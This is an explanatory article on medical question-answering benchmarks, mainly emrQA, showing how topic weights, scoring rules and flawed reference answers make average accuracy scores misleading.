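# Medical question-answering models by topic: where accuracy breaks down and why average scores mislead

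## Benchmark scores and how an average is built from topics

A medical question-answering model takes a question about health, or about a particular patient, and returns an answer. Most current ones are language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. They usually report a single aggregate score, the average of a model's results over every question in the set. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested 14 models on 3,076 medical questions in *From Small to Large*. The best, Qwen 3.7 Plus, got 88.3% right.

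Those questions also fall into topics, which are groups that share a subject, such as medication or smoking. A model can do well in one topic and badly in another, so very different results across topics can produce the same 88.3%.

### Two tasks under one name

A doctor who wants to know what dose of a blood-pressure drug a patient takes needs that patient's record, because general medical knowledge can't supply the answer. Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun (2020), in *Clinical Reading Comprehension*, formally define the task as answering a question about a clinical note by returning one unbroken stretch of the note, called a span. Bardhan, Roberts and Wang (2024), in *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records*, reviewed 47 papers on answering from records and argue for treating the task separately from the rest of medical question answering. Hospital notes have their own vocabulary,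 grammar and structure, and privacy law limits who may share them. A system that reads scientific articles can also favor an answer that many articles agree on, but this doesn't help with a fact about one patient. The most popular benchmark in their review was *emrQA* (Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues, 2018), which was built from hospital notes. Newer versions of the task require more than a span. The version in *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses* requires a 75-word answer that cites particular sentences of the note.

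The other task is answering from medical knowledge, as in an exam. Nananukul and Kejriwal used four benchmarks of this kind. MedQA-USMLE comes from the United States medical licensing exam, MedMCQA from Indian entrance exams, and MedBullets from a question bank for American doctors preparing for their board exams. PubMedQA is closer to the reading task, since the model is given a study's abstract and must classify the study's result as yes, no or maybe.

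A model's measured accuracy depends heavily on the question format. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer choices from three of the benchmarks and asked for free text, the mean accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

### Scoring a single answer

Every measure compares a model's answer with a reference answer, the one that counts as correct. A multiple-choice answer is correct if its letter matches the reference. Answers that are spans of text are harder to score. The two most common measures for them are exact match (EM) and F1, both used in *SQuAD* (2016), a general reading benchmark built on Wikipedia articles. EM is the share of answers identical to the reference answer, while F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words.

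The procedure in *BOS Summary* (2026) is typical of current practice. The scorer puts both texts into lower case, strips punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and counts the words that the two texts share. Precision P is that count divided by the length of the model's answer. Recall R is the same count divided by the length of the reference answer. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

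If a question has several reference answers, the model gets its best score against any of them.

In an example from Yue and colleagues, a question asks whether a patient has known drug allergies. The reference answer is "ALLERGIES: He had no known drug allergies", and the model returned "He had no known drug allergies". The two strings differ, so EM is 0. All six of the model's words appear in the reference, so P = 6/6 = 1. The reference has seven words, so R = 6/7, and F1 is 12/13, or about 92%. The model's answer is clinically correct, so F1 is a fairer measure of it than EM.

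F1 can also understate a serious error. Suppose the model had returned "He had known drug allergies". Five words overlap, so P is still 1, R is 5/7, and F1 is 83%. Omitting "no" reverses the medical meaning but lowers F1 by only nine points.

In *SQuAD*, human answers scored only 77.0% on exact match (EM) and 86.8% on F1 against other people's answers to the same questions, mostly because one person included a phrase that another left out. Authors sometimes loosen EM for this reason, as Pampari and colleagues did for emrQA, so two papers' EM figures may not be comparable. Neither measure works well for free-text answers, and researchers often use a second language model to judge those instead. Nananukul and Kejriwal used Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, and a human expert agreed with 49 of the 50 verdicts checked.

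F1 also applies to classification, where the answer is a label such as "current smoker". Precision is then the share of patients given that label who really are current smokers, and recall is the share of current smokers the model identified.

### Micro and macro averages

There are two common ways to combine question scores into an average. A micro average counts every question equally, so large topics affect it most. A macro average is the plain mean of the scores for each topic or class, regardless of how many questions each contains.

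*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 100 cases in three classes. The model labels 80 correctly, so the micro average is 80.0%. Macro recall is lower, at 74.4%, because the model finds only half the members of one class. When each case has exactly one label, micro F1 equals accuracy, since every error adds one false positive and one false negative.

*SQuAD* calls its F1 "macro-averaged" because it is the mean of per-question scores. Every question counts equally in that mean, so it is a micro average in the sense used here.

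Nananukul and Kejriwal's results can serve as an example if we treat each of the four benchmarks as a topic. Their "overall" score is a micro average, while the macro column below is the plain mean of the four scores.

| | MedQA-USMLE | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | MedBullets | Micro average | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 41.4% | 32.5% | 16.3% | 9.9% | | |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 87.0 |
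| Mistral Large 3 | 88.8 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 82.2 | 83.7 | 82.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.9 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 77.2 | 82.9 | 81.0 |
| MedGemma 4B | 85.5 | 73.0 | 74.8 | 69.3 | 78.1 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 58.4 | 77.8 | 57.4 | 65.2 | 65.3 |

MedGemma 4B, a small model Google trained for medicine, scores 2.4 points lower on the macro average than on the micro average. Its worst topic is also the smallest, so it has a weight of barely a tenth in the micro average.

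### The aggregate as a weighted sum

Write wₖ for topic k's share of the questions and aₖ for the model's accuracy in it. The aggregate A is then

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

For Qwen 3.7 Plus, the average score is 0.414 × 94.7 + 0.325 × 83.8 + 0.163 × 81.6 + 0.099 × 87.8, which equals 88.3 apart from rounding. The equation is an identity and involves no modelling assumption. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, prove the same identity for elections, where a county's vote share is the sum of its groups' vote shares, each multiplied by the group's share of the voters. Political scientists have struggled for decades to infer the groups' vote shares from county totals alone. Inferring a model's topic scores from its aggregate score is the same problem, usually with only one total to work from.

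That single total does set a limit. Take one topic with share w and accuracy a, and let r be the accuracy on everything else:

A = wa + (1 − w)r

The topic's accuracy is lowest when the model gets everything else right, so set r = 1 and solve for a. This gives a = 1 − (1 − A)/w. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so the lowest value possible is

max(0, 1 − (1 − A)/w)

A model with 95% accuracy on 1,000 questions made 50 mistakes, and all 50 could be in one topic. If that topic has half the questions, the model still got at least 450 of 500 right, or 90%. If it has 10% of the questions, the model may have got only 50 of 100 right. If it has 5%, there are only 50 questions in the topic, and the model may have failed every one. Accuracy on a topic can be as low as zero whenever the topic's share of the questions is no larger than the overall error rate. Smoking questions make up about 1% of emrQA's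 question-answer pairs, so a model could score 99% overall without answering any of them correctly.

In *Monotone Ecological Inference*, Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) give a general version of this calculation, the "method of bounds", which goes back to Duncan and Davis in 1953. They show that the limits can't be tightened without further information, because each limit is reached by some pattern of results consistent with the totals. They also warn that the range is often too wide to be very useful.

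Qwen 3.7 Plus's scores in the table support that warning. Its aggregate alone is consistent with a MedBullets score as low as zero, but the model scored 87.8%. For MedQA-USMLE, the lowest possible score is 72%, and the model scored 94.7%. The formula gives how low a topic score could be, given the aggregate, but not how likely a low score is. Determining whether a model does poorly on a topic requires a score for that topic.

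Scores by topic require someone to choose the topics first. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) looks for the worst performance over all subpopulations above a chosen size, without naming groups in advance. If the search can group cases by whether the model got them right, the worst group is formed by putting the mistakes together, and its accuracy is the floor derived above. Grouping by patient characteristics gives a less pessimistic result. In the paper's example, the errors of a model predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin varied considerably across combinations of age and race. The paper suggests a minimum subpopulation size of 5% for this example, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

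### A different mix of questions

The people who assemble a benchmark determine how much each topic counts toward the average score, and a clinic's questions will rarely have the same mix of topics. Weighting the model's accuracy on each topic by the clinic's shares vₖ instead of the benchmark's shares wₖ gives the accuracy to expect at the clinic.

Take an invented benchmark with 80% of its questions on drug side effects and 20% on dosing for patients with kidney disease. A model scores 95% on side effects and 60% on kidney dosing:

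0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88%

A kidney clinic adopts it, and there the shares are 30% and 70%:

0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5%

The model and its accuracy in each topic are the same in both places. The 17.5-point drop comes entirely from moving half the questions from a topic where the model scores 95% to one where it scores 60%.

Reweighting corrects only for the mix of topics. It assumes that accuracy within a topic is the same in the clinic as on the benchmark, which is often optimistic. For example, the clinic's dosing questions may be harder than the benchmark's. Li and colleagues point to earlier work in which models lost accuracy even on new test data made by nearly the same process as the old data.

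### When two models change places

Which of two models scores higher overall can also depend on the mix of benchmarks. Mistral Large 3 beats Qwen 3.5 9B overall, 83.7% to 82.9%, but the smaller Qwen leads by 3.1 points on MedQA-USMLE, the largest of the four benchmarks, and the confidence intervals there barely overlap. If MedQA-USMLE made up more than about 53% of the questions instead of 41%, with the other three benchmarks kept in proportion, Qwen would have the higher overall score. Llama 3.1 8B trails MedGemma 4B by 13 points overall but scores 3 points higher on PubMedQA, though with 500 questions that lead could be chance.

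A model can score higher than another in *every* topic and still have a lower overall score. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, or Simpson's reversal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early Covid-19 data: the share of cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China, yet within each age group it was higher in China. This can happen only when the two countries' cases have different age mixes.

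Two models that answer the same questions have the same mix, and this rules the reversal out. Call their topic accuracies xₖ and yₖ. The gap between their aggregates is

w₁(x₁ − y₁) + w₂(x₂ − y₂) + … + wₙ(xₙ − yₙ)

If the first model is better on every topic, every bracket is positive, and so is the sum. The same holds for a macro average, where all the weights are equal.

When two models are tested on different question sets, the model that is more accurate on every type of question can still have the lower average. Suppose model X scores 95% on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, while model Y scores 90% and 50%. X would average 67% on a set that is 80% hard questions, while Y would average 82% on a set that is 80% easy questions. Published scores can mislead in the same way when they come from different benchmarks or from different samples of one benchmark.

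Abstention has the same effect, but less visibly. Suppose both models get the same 500 easy and 500 hard questions and may decline to answer. X attempts everything and gets 775 right, or 77.5%. Y attempts 450 easy questions and gets 405 right, but attempts only 50 hard ones and gets 25 right. Y therefore scores 86% on the 500 questions it attempted. Easy questions make up 90% of the weight in Y's average, compared with 50% in X's, because Y declined most of the hard ones.

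The remedy is to score every question, whether or not the model answers it. Every question then stays in the denominator, so the weights stay equal and no reversal can occur. If a refusal counts as an error, Y falls to 43%. Some benchmarks include questions that the text doesn't answer, and refusing to answer those can be correct. In QuAC, a set of questions asked in conversation, a question counts as unanswerable when at least half of its reference answers mark it that way. *BOS Summary* follows the rule that a model must abstain on such a question to get credit.

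F1 averaged question by question behaves like accuracy. For classification, however, researchers often pool all the counts and compute a single F1 from the totals. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) points out that a model can be ahead on the average of individual scores and behind on the pooled one. This can happen because pooled F1 is a weighted mean of the topic F1s, where a topic's weight is the number of positive labels in the reference plus the number the model predicted. Two models that predict different numbers of positives get different weights on identical questions, so one can score higher on every topic and still have a lower pooled F1.

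## emrQA's five topics and the first results of 2018

emrQA has five topics because Pampari and colleagues assembled it from five older sets of annotated hospital notes. Writing the questions and answers by hand would have taken too long. For *Annotating Electronic Medical Records for Question Answering* (2018), eleven medical students wrote 5,696 questions about 71 patient records but answered only 1,747 of them. Privacy rules also keep hospital notes away from the crowdworkers who wrote the questions for *SQuAD*. Pampari and colleagues therefore had a program generate the questions and answers, using work that medical experts had already done for other purposes.

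### From physicians' questions to logical forms

The wording came from real questions. Pampari and colleagues collected 976 by polling physicians at the Veterans Administration about what they often want to know from a record. They added the students' 5,696 questions and 15 from an observational study of physicians.

A program called MetaMap, which recognizes medical terms, then replaced each specific term with a placeholder. "What is the dosage of insulin?" became

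What is the dosage of |medication|?

An emrQA question template about a drug can be used for any drug. The software MetaMap made mistakes in producing the roughly 2,000 original templates, so experts reviewed and corrected them, leaving 680. The templates kept the physicians' shorthand, such as "pt" for "patient". The most common subjects were test results (11% of templates), medications for a problem (9%) and whether the patient had a given problem (8%). Dosage was one of many less common subjects.

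Physicians ask for the same fact in different words, so one physician gave every template a logical form, a symbolic statement of what the question asks for. The form for dosage is

MedicationEvent (|medication|) [dosage=x]

The question names the drug, and x stands for the information the answer must provide. *Entity-Enriched Neural Models for Clinical Question Answering* (Rawat, Weng and colleagues, 2020) lists six templates that share this logical form, including "How much |medication| does the patient take per day?" The 680 templates correspond to 94 logical forms, an average of about seven wordings per form.

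Other forms are more complicated. Almost half the templates (47%) contain a relation between two events, such as a test that reveals a condition. Some compare values. A question about lab results that are too high becomes

LabEvent (x) [date=x, (result=x)>lab.refhigh]

Here lab.refhigh is the top of the healthy range for that test. This limit comes from outside medical knowledge, which about 12% of the templates use.

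### Filling in the drug and its dose

The answers came from expert annotations made for the i2b2 challenges, in which research teams competed to extract information from the same hospital notes. For the 2009 medication challenge, the experts marked each drug and details such as its dose and frequency.

In Pampari and colleagues' example, a note contains "nitroglycerin 40 mg daily, evening". The annotation records the medication as nitroglycerin and the dosage as 40 mg. The program puts the drug's name into the template to form the question "What is the dosage of Nitroglycerin?" and copies 40 mg from the annotation as the answer. It can do the same with the other five wordings, so one annotated dose can produce six question-answer pairs.

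The program also stores the whole line of the note that contains the answer as the reference answer. Pampari and colleagues chose the whole line because a value without its context can mislead a doctor. For example, a patient's hypertension can go in and out of control during treatment, so the reference answer to whether it is under control consists of several lines from different dates. A third of emrQA's questions have more than one such line, and one has 61. A line is the text between two line breaks, so it can start or stop mid-sentence.

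Only 53% of emrQA's question types have answers. For example, no annotation recorded how much a patient smokes, so the program produced only the wording and logical form of that question. Pampari and colleagues checked 500 generated questions for grammar and found errors in fewer than 5%. A physician reviewed the overall process for producing answers.

### Five topics of very unequal size

Each topic corresponds to one main i2b2 challenge. *Heart disease risk factors detection from electronic health records* (Houssein, Mohamed and Ali, 2023) lists the challenges' years and tasks. The counts below come from the 2018 paper, and the shares and pairs per note are calculated from them.

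| Topic | Source challenge | Notes | Question-answer pairs | Share of pairs | Pairs per note | Answer type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medications | 2009, drugs and their details | 261 | 255,908 | 56.1% | 980 | Line from the note |
| Relations | 2010, links between problems, tests and treatments | 425 | 141,243 | 31.0% | 332 | Line from the note |
| Heart disease | 2014, risk factors over time | 119 | 30,731 | 6.7% | 258 | Line from the note |
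| Obesity | 2008, obesity and related diseases | 1,118 | 23,437 | 5.1% | 21 | Label for the whole note |
| Smoking | 2006, smoking status | 502 | 4,518 | 1.0% | 9 | Label for the whole note |
| Total | | 2,425 | 455,837 | 100% | 188 | |

Each of the 119 heart disease "notes" covers one patient. Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues joined each patient's four or five dated notes into one document, according to their code repository.

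In an average over all these pairs, the smoking questions account for one point and the three small topics together for about 13, so a model could get every question in those three topics wrong and still score 87%. A model that got all of those questions right but 23% of the medication questions wrong would lose the same 13 points.

These weights have little to do with how often doctors ask about each subject. The smoking topic has nearly twice as many notes as the medication topic but less than a fiftieth as many questions. A hospital note may list many drugs, each with several details, and every detail yields a question in several wordings. For smoking, annotators gave each record one label. According to *Automated Detection of Substance-Use Status and Related Information from Clinical Text*, pulmonologists sorted the 502 records into five categories, such as current smoker and past smoker.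 Smoking and obesity together have two-thirds of emrQA's notes but 6% of its questions.

Limiting how many questions each template can produce changes the mix of topics. *Attention-based Aspect Reasoning for Knowledge Base Question Answering on Clinical Notes* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset built with such a limit from the annotations of seven i2b2 tasks, including the five above. Medications make up 21% of its 8,952 question-answer pairs and smoking 7%.

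The mix of topics within emrQA also changed in August 2018, when Pampari and colleagues added new kinds of relation questions and questions about diseases that accompany obesity. The larger release has 1,957,835 pairs, of which 68% are about relations, 18% about obesity and 12% about medications. The smoking topic still has 4,518 pairs, now 0.2% of the total.

A model that gets 60% of medication questions right and 90% of all others would score about 73% on the question mix in the 2018 paper and 86% or 87% on the later one. Two averages reported for "emrQA" may therefore cover very different sets of questions.

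### The scores of 2018

Pampari and colleagues split emrQA by answer type and tested one model on each part. They did not publish a score for any single topic or an average over all five.

*emrQA* used DrQA, a neural network that had been among the best models on *SQuAD*, for the topics whose answers are lines of text. The model was trained on 47,605 questions and tested on 9,966, with one randomly chosen wording of each question. It scored 59.2% exact match and 60.6 F1, compared with 69.5% and 78.8 on *SQuAD*. If the test questions had the same mix as the full dataset, about 60% were on medications, 33% on relations and 7% on heart disease.

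For smoking and obesity, the emrQA paper used logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Its inputs were the words of the question and the note, with rarer words given more weight. The classifier was trained on 1,276 examples and labeled 36.6% of another 320 correctly.

A single average would have almost hidden that second result. The average of the two scores, weighted by the number of pairs in each part, is roughly 57.8%, only 1.4 points below DrQA's score alone.

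#### A looser exact match

The 59.2% also depends on a scoring rule that Pampari and colleagues wrote for emrQA. Ordinary EM is a harsh test when the reference is an entire line from a hospital note. Their version has two parts:

- If the specific answer is known, such as 40 mg, the prediction counts as correct when it contains that answer.
- Otherwise, the prediction counts as correct when it lies within 20 characters of the reference line's position in the note.

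For the nitroglycerin question, a prediction of "40 mg daily" would fail ordinary EM but pass the looser version, which is sensible because a doctor would accept the answer. But the looser rule can also accept a wrong answer. Yue and colleagues quote a line from emrQA that lists "K-Dur 20 BID, Nexium 20, lasix 160 BID". If the question were about the dose of Nexium, a model that returned "K-Dur 20 BID" would pass despite finding the wrong drug, because its answer contains the required "20".

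Because many questions have several reference lines, Pampari and colleagues scored the model on its ten best predictions and averaged both EM and F1 over the number of reference answers. They note that both measures were far lower under the ordinary definitions. DrQA's real shortfall compared with *SQuAD* was therefore larger than the ten-point difference in EM.

#### What later models scored

These scores are now out of date. In 2020 Rawat and colleagues tested clinicalBERT, a language model trained further on clinical notes, on emrQA passages of about 15 to 20 sentences. It reached 65.1% EM and 72.5 F1 when it had trained on every wording of the questions. When the test wordings were left out of training, its F1 fell to 65.5, so part of the higher score came from familiarity with the templates.

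Current models do far better on similar questions. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), the best model correctly answered 95.3% of 1,664 questions about breast cancer patients. Researchers still train models on emrQA. In *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (2026), Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues tuned four medical language models on it and found that the models' scores for overlap with the reference answers were at least 35% lower on notes from a Pakistani hospital network.

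### Accuracy by logical form

Instead of topic scores, Pampari and colleagues reported DrQA's accuracy by logical form, averaging EM over all the questions that share one. They give three examples:

| What the question asks | Type of logical form | EM |
|---|---|---|
| When did the patient stop a medication? | Single attribute | 55.3% |
| For which conditions did the patient have a test? | Single relation | 32.2% |
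| Which conditions did a treatment improve, worsen or cause? | Multiple relations | 12.6% |

The pattern makes sense because the first question requires a model to find the drug and a date attached to it, while the third requires it to find the treatment and a condition, then work out from the text whether one affected the other. The treatment and condition may be several sentences apart. Pampari and colleagues analyzed errors in a sample of 50 questions and found that 38% required combining information from more than one sentence. In another 14%, DrQA returned an incomplete piece of text that left out the answer.

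Each row covers a single logical form, though, not an average over every form of its type. The 55.3% is DrQA's score on one question about end dates, in its various wordings, and its accuracy on doses could be quite different. All three scores are below the overall 59.2%, so DrQA must have done better on some forms that the table leaves out. The three forms have about the same number of test questions, so the decline isn't a result of testing the harder forms on far fewer questions.

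DrQA also did badly on questions that involve time or arithmetic, scoring less than 16% EM. One such question asks for any LDL cholesterol reading above 100 mg/dl in the last six years, and the reference line includes "LDL 115". Answering it requires comparing 115 with 100 and checking that the reading is recent enough. DrQA selects text that resembles an answer and has no separate step for comparing numbers or dates.

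DrQA also did poorly on questions that need outside medical knowledge. Pampari and colleagues attribute this to its word representations, which came from general rather than medical text. They add that the largest share of the arithmetic and medical-knowledge questions came from the heart disease notes.

### A weak topic or a weak skill

This last detail makes a topic score hard to interpret. If DrQA had scored 20% on heart disease, the cause might have been trouble with the language of cardiology, or trouble with dates and numbers in any field.

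In emrQA, the task changes with the topic because the annotations determined which questions the program could generate. In the medication notes, experts had linked drugs to their attributes, so most of the questions require looking up a detail. In the relation notes, they had linked tests and treatments to conditions, so the questions are about those links. The heart disease annotators recorded whether each risk factor was present before, during or after the date of the note, and marked evidence such as high cholesterol readings. Pampari and colleagues used these notes mainly for questions about time and quantity. The smoking and obesity notes allow only classification.

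An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Say a model answers 60% of simple lookups and 15% of date questions correctly, whatever the subject. If 5% of medication questions and 80% of heart disease questions involve dates, its topic scores are

Medications: 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 15 = 57.75%

Heart disease: 0.20 × 60 + 0.80 × 15 = 24%

The model is no worse at heart disease than at medications, despite the gap of almost 34 points. A cardiologist looking up only doses would get the right answer 60% of the time. A kidney specialist asking when a lab value changed would get it 15% of the time, and could not easily have predicted this from the low heart disease score.

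The topics differ in document length and number of question-answer pairs, as well as in the skill they require. The heart disease documents consist of several notes joined together, so a model has more text to search. The topic also has fewer than an eighth as many question-answer pairs as medications, which gives a model less to learn from. Either difference could lower the score even if the questions were equally hard.

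To tell these explanations apart, we need questions that test the same skill in different topics, and emrQA probably has some. Pampari and colleagues classified 105 questions by hand and found that 18% involved time and 13% arithmetic. Heart disease has only 7% of the pairs, so if the sample was at all representative, many of those questions came from other topics. A model that failed date questions in every topic but could look up simple facts in the heart disease notes would have a problem with dates. If it failed both kinds of question in the heart disease notes but did well on both elsewhere, the problem would be something about those notes, which could still be their length.

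emrQA's files record the source challenge and logical form of every question-answer pair, so part of this comparison could be made with existing data. The 2018 paper reports results only by logical form. A full table of topics against logical forms would still have gaps, because the smoking annotations contain no lab values to compare or doses to look up.

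## Medication and relation questions in emrQA: what the gap between their scores meant

In 2020, Yue and colleagues published separate scores for emrQA's two largest topics, medications and relations. All six of their models did far worse on medications. Most of the gap seems to have come from emrQA's reference answers rather than from the models' difficulty reading drug information.

### The same gap in every model

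DocReader was the best model overall. It is the text-reading part of the DrQA system that Pampari and colleagues had used. Yue and colleagues trained and tested it separately on each topic, using different notes for training and testing. They scored it with the ordinary definition of exact match (EM), so their figures aren't comparable with the 59.2% from 2018.

| | Medications, EM | Medications, F1 | Relations, EM | Relations, F1 |
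|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocReader | 25.7 | 70.5 | 86.9 | 94.9 |
| ClinicalBERT | 24.1 | 69.1 | 85.3 | 93.1 |
| BiDAF | 23.4 | 67.2 | 82.7 | 91.3 |
| Medical experts, 50 questions per topic | 26.0 | 74.7 | 92.0 | 95.4 |

The six models' F1 scores differed by less than 4 points within a topic, but each model's F1 score differed by 23 to 25 points between topics. Since the gap was nearly the same for every model, it probably came from the topics themselves.

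The last row of the table supports this. Yue and colleagues had medical experts answer 50 sampled questions from each topic, then scored those answers against emrQA's. The experts' F1 was 20.7 points lower on medications than on relations, close to DocReader's gap of 24.4 points. Medical experts can read a drug list, so their lower score on medications must have another cause.

The experts' 74.7 on medications is also well below the 86.8 F1 that people scored against each other on *SQuAD*.

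Two experts also graded emrQA's answers from 1 to 5. Answers to relation questions averaged 4.75, and answers to medication questions averaged 3.92. A grade of 4 meant that an answer had the key parts but missed a few details or included a few irrelevant ones. The typical medication answer was therefore good enough for a person to use, but a poor reference for scoring a model's answers word by word.

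### Sentences cut off by line breaks

The layout of the notes caused the problem. emrQA's reference answers are whole lines, and most notes from the 2009 medication challenge split many sentences across lines, so many reference answers were broken sentences. In the relations topic, most reference answers were complete sentences with nothing extra.

For example, one question asks whether a patient has ever been on Flagyl, an antibiotic. The right answer is "Clindamycin was changed to Flagyl". The reference answer in emrQA leaves out the first four words and includes part of another sentence, which reports that the patient had no fever by discharge.

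Another question asks for the prescribed dose of hydrochlorothiazide, a blood-pressure drug. The reference answer is the line "ADDITIONAL COMMENTS: 1.) Take hydrochlorothiazide 25mg daily and atenolol 50mg daily for your". A model that returned "Take hydrochlorothiazide 25mg daily" would give a doctor the answer they wanted but fail EM. All four of its words appear among the reference's 13, so precision is 1, recall is 4/13, and F1 is only 47%.

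Suppose the model instead returns "atenolol 50mg daily", the dose of the wrong drug. Precision is still 1, recall is 3/13, and F1 is 38%, only nine points below the score for the right dose. To score 100% on this reference, a model has to predict where the line began and ended, which has no medical importance.

Yue and colleagues tried to repair the answers with sentence-splitting software and simple rules, but found it very hard to produce answers that were both short and complete.

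### What DocReader got wrong

Yue and colleagues also sampled 50 answers from each topic that had failed EM, and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Medications | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Answer has the key information but different boundaries | 78% | 66% |
| Answer is correct but missing from emrQA's references | 2% | 18% |
| Question is ambiguous | 8% | 4% |
| Reference answer is wrong | 2% | 2% |
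| Answer leaves out the key information | 4% | 0% |
| Question may need outside medical knowledge | 2% | 2% |
| Other | 4% | 8% |

Yue and colleagues attribute the first four causes to the dataset. Together, these causes make up 90% of the sample in both topics. The ambiguous questions include "What is the patient's low history?", which makes no sense because the program put "low" where a medical term belonged.

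Correct answers were missing from the reference answers much more often for relation questions than for medication questions. In one example, the question was whether the record mentions fluid. The reference answer in emrQA is a line about fluid in the sinuses, while DocReader returned a line about fluid around the lungs. Both lines answer the question, but only the sinus line is counted as correct.

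DocReader did make real mistakes. When asked for the current dose of Lasix, it returned "BID" (twice a day) and left out the amount.

The 90% share is the same in both topics, but it matters far more for medications, where DocReader had about five times as many failures to explain. The samples came from a set of development notes on which DocReader failed EM on 70.8% of medication questions and 13.6% of relation questions. If a tenth of those failures were its own fault, its real error rates were

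Medications: 0.10 × 70.8 = 7.1%

Relations: 0.10 × 13.6 = 1.4%

The gap shrinks from 57 points to about 6. This estimate is rough, since each "tenth" is only five answers out of 50. It also gives the model credit for ambiguous questions and treats every exact match as a good answer, although DocReader may sometimes have reproduced a broken line. Medication questions may still have been somewhat harder for DocReader, but by much less than the EM scores suggest.

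### Longer notes and fewer questions

The two topics also differ in note length and number of training questions. Yue and colleagues ran experiments relevant to both differences.

A shortage of training questions doesn't explain the gap. DocReader did about as well with 20% of the medication questions as with all of them, and for relations, 5% was enough. Many of the questions repeat the same few templates, so the model learned little from extra ones. Every version was trained on the same set of notes, though, so more notes might still help.

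Note length explains some of the gap. The medication notes average 1,063 words and the relation notes 889. When Yue and colleagues gave DocReader only the section containing the answer, about 100 words on average, the gap fell from 24 points to 18. DocReader's F1 rose from 70.5 to 77.1 on medications, but only from 94.9 to 95.0 on relations.

DocReader scored 77.1, higher than the experts' 74.7, so the experts' score isn't a ceiling. DocReader may have scored higher because a model trained on thousands of emrQA answers can learn where they tend to start and stop, even when those places make no sense to a doctor. The experts also answered only 50 questions, so their score is imprecise. Either way, a further gain on medications could mean that a model had become better at imitating broken lines. Yue and colleagues warn that higher scores against these answers may not lead to better results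 in practice.

### One model, two averages

Averaging the two topics would hide the gap, and the average would depend heavily on which version of emrQA the weights came from. Yue and colleagues did not publish such an average. The calculation below uses their topic scores only to illustrate the effect of weighting.

The 2018 paper counted 255,908 medication questions and 141,243 relation questions, so medications have 64.4% of the weight:

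0.644 × 70.5 + 0.356 × 94.9 ≈ 79 F1

Yue and colleagues used a later release with many more relation questions, and removed answers longer than 20 words. That left 222,957 medication questions and 904,592 relation questions, so medications have only 19.8% of the weight:

0.198 × 70.5 + 0.802 × 94.9 ≈ 90 F1

Changing the topic weights raises the average by 11 points, even though the model and its topic scores stay the same. The same change raises average EM from about 47% to 75%. The macro average is about 83 F1 with either set of weights.

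The weights also affect how much improving each topic raises the average. Raising medication F1 by 10 points would add 6.4 points with the 2018 counts, but only 2 with the later ones.

The 904,592 relation questions come from only 423 notes, or more than 2,100 per note, so there is little reason to prefer the later weights.

### Relation questions about new notes

The relations score had a different weakness. The reference answers were mostly sound, but DocReader's high score didn't carry over to new material.

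Yue and colleagues had medical experts write 50 questions about notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records that emrQA doesn't use. Some questions kept emrQA's wording but named medical problems or treatments missing from the training questions. Others reworded an emrQA question, and the rest asked for something new, such as which chemotherapy drugs a patient was receiving.

| Type of question | Number | EM | F1 |
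|---|---|---|---|
| emrQA wording, new medical terms | 12 | 58% | 72 |
| Reworded emrQA question | 21 | 38% | 57 |
| Entirely new question | 17 | 29% | 35 |
| All 50 | 50 | 40% | 53 |
| emrQA's own relations test | 181,464 | 87% | 95 |

DocReader's EM fell from 87% to 40%, and to 29% on the entirely new questions. ClinicalBERT's training had included notes from MIMIC-III, yet its overall EM was almost the same, at 38%, and its EM on new questions was 24%. Its F1 was higher, at 60 against DocReader's 53.

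The 29% is 5 answers out of 17 and the 38% is 8 out of 21, so the difference between them could easily be chance, but the overall fall is too large for that.

Part of the drop may come from a change in the reference answers, which experts chose by hand instead of copying whole lines. This could explain some of the loss on the 12 questions with familiar wording, but it can't easily explain why F1 was half as high on entirely new questions, because experts chose the answers for both sets.

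A more likely explanation is that a model could often find the right line in emrQA by searching for the question's main term. Yue and colleagues found the question's key phrase in all 50 of the reference answers they examined for relation questions, and in 96% of those for medication questions. This kind of search fails when a doctor asks about Flagyl and the note uses the drug's generic name, metronidazole.

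When Rawat and colleagues changed only the wording of questions, clinicalBERT lost 7 points of F1 on the unfamiliar phrasings. DocReader lost 42 points when Yue and colleagues changed the wording, the notes and sometimes the information requested.

A hospital choosing a model in 2020 could therefore have misread both topic scores. The medication score was too low because many correct answers didn't match broken reference answers. The relations score was accurate for emrQA's own questions but far too high to predict performance on another hospital's notes. Yue and colleagues didn't test the medication model on new notes, so it's unclear whether its score would have dropped as much.

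### Faulty answers in later benchmarks

Later benchmarks have similar faults, which can also be concentrated in particular topics. A well-known example is MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 57 subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked, but estimated that about 6.5% of questions across the whole benchmark contained errors. A low virology score on MMLU is therefore weak evidence that a model knows little virology.

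#### Missing figures in MedQA

OpenAI's o1 missed 63 of the 1,273 questions in MedQA, the licensing-exam benchmark, in early 2025, for an accuracy of 95%. In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) checked all 63 and traced each back to its original question bank.

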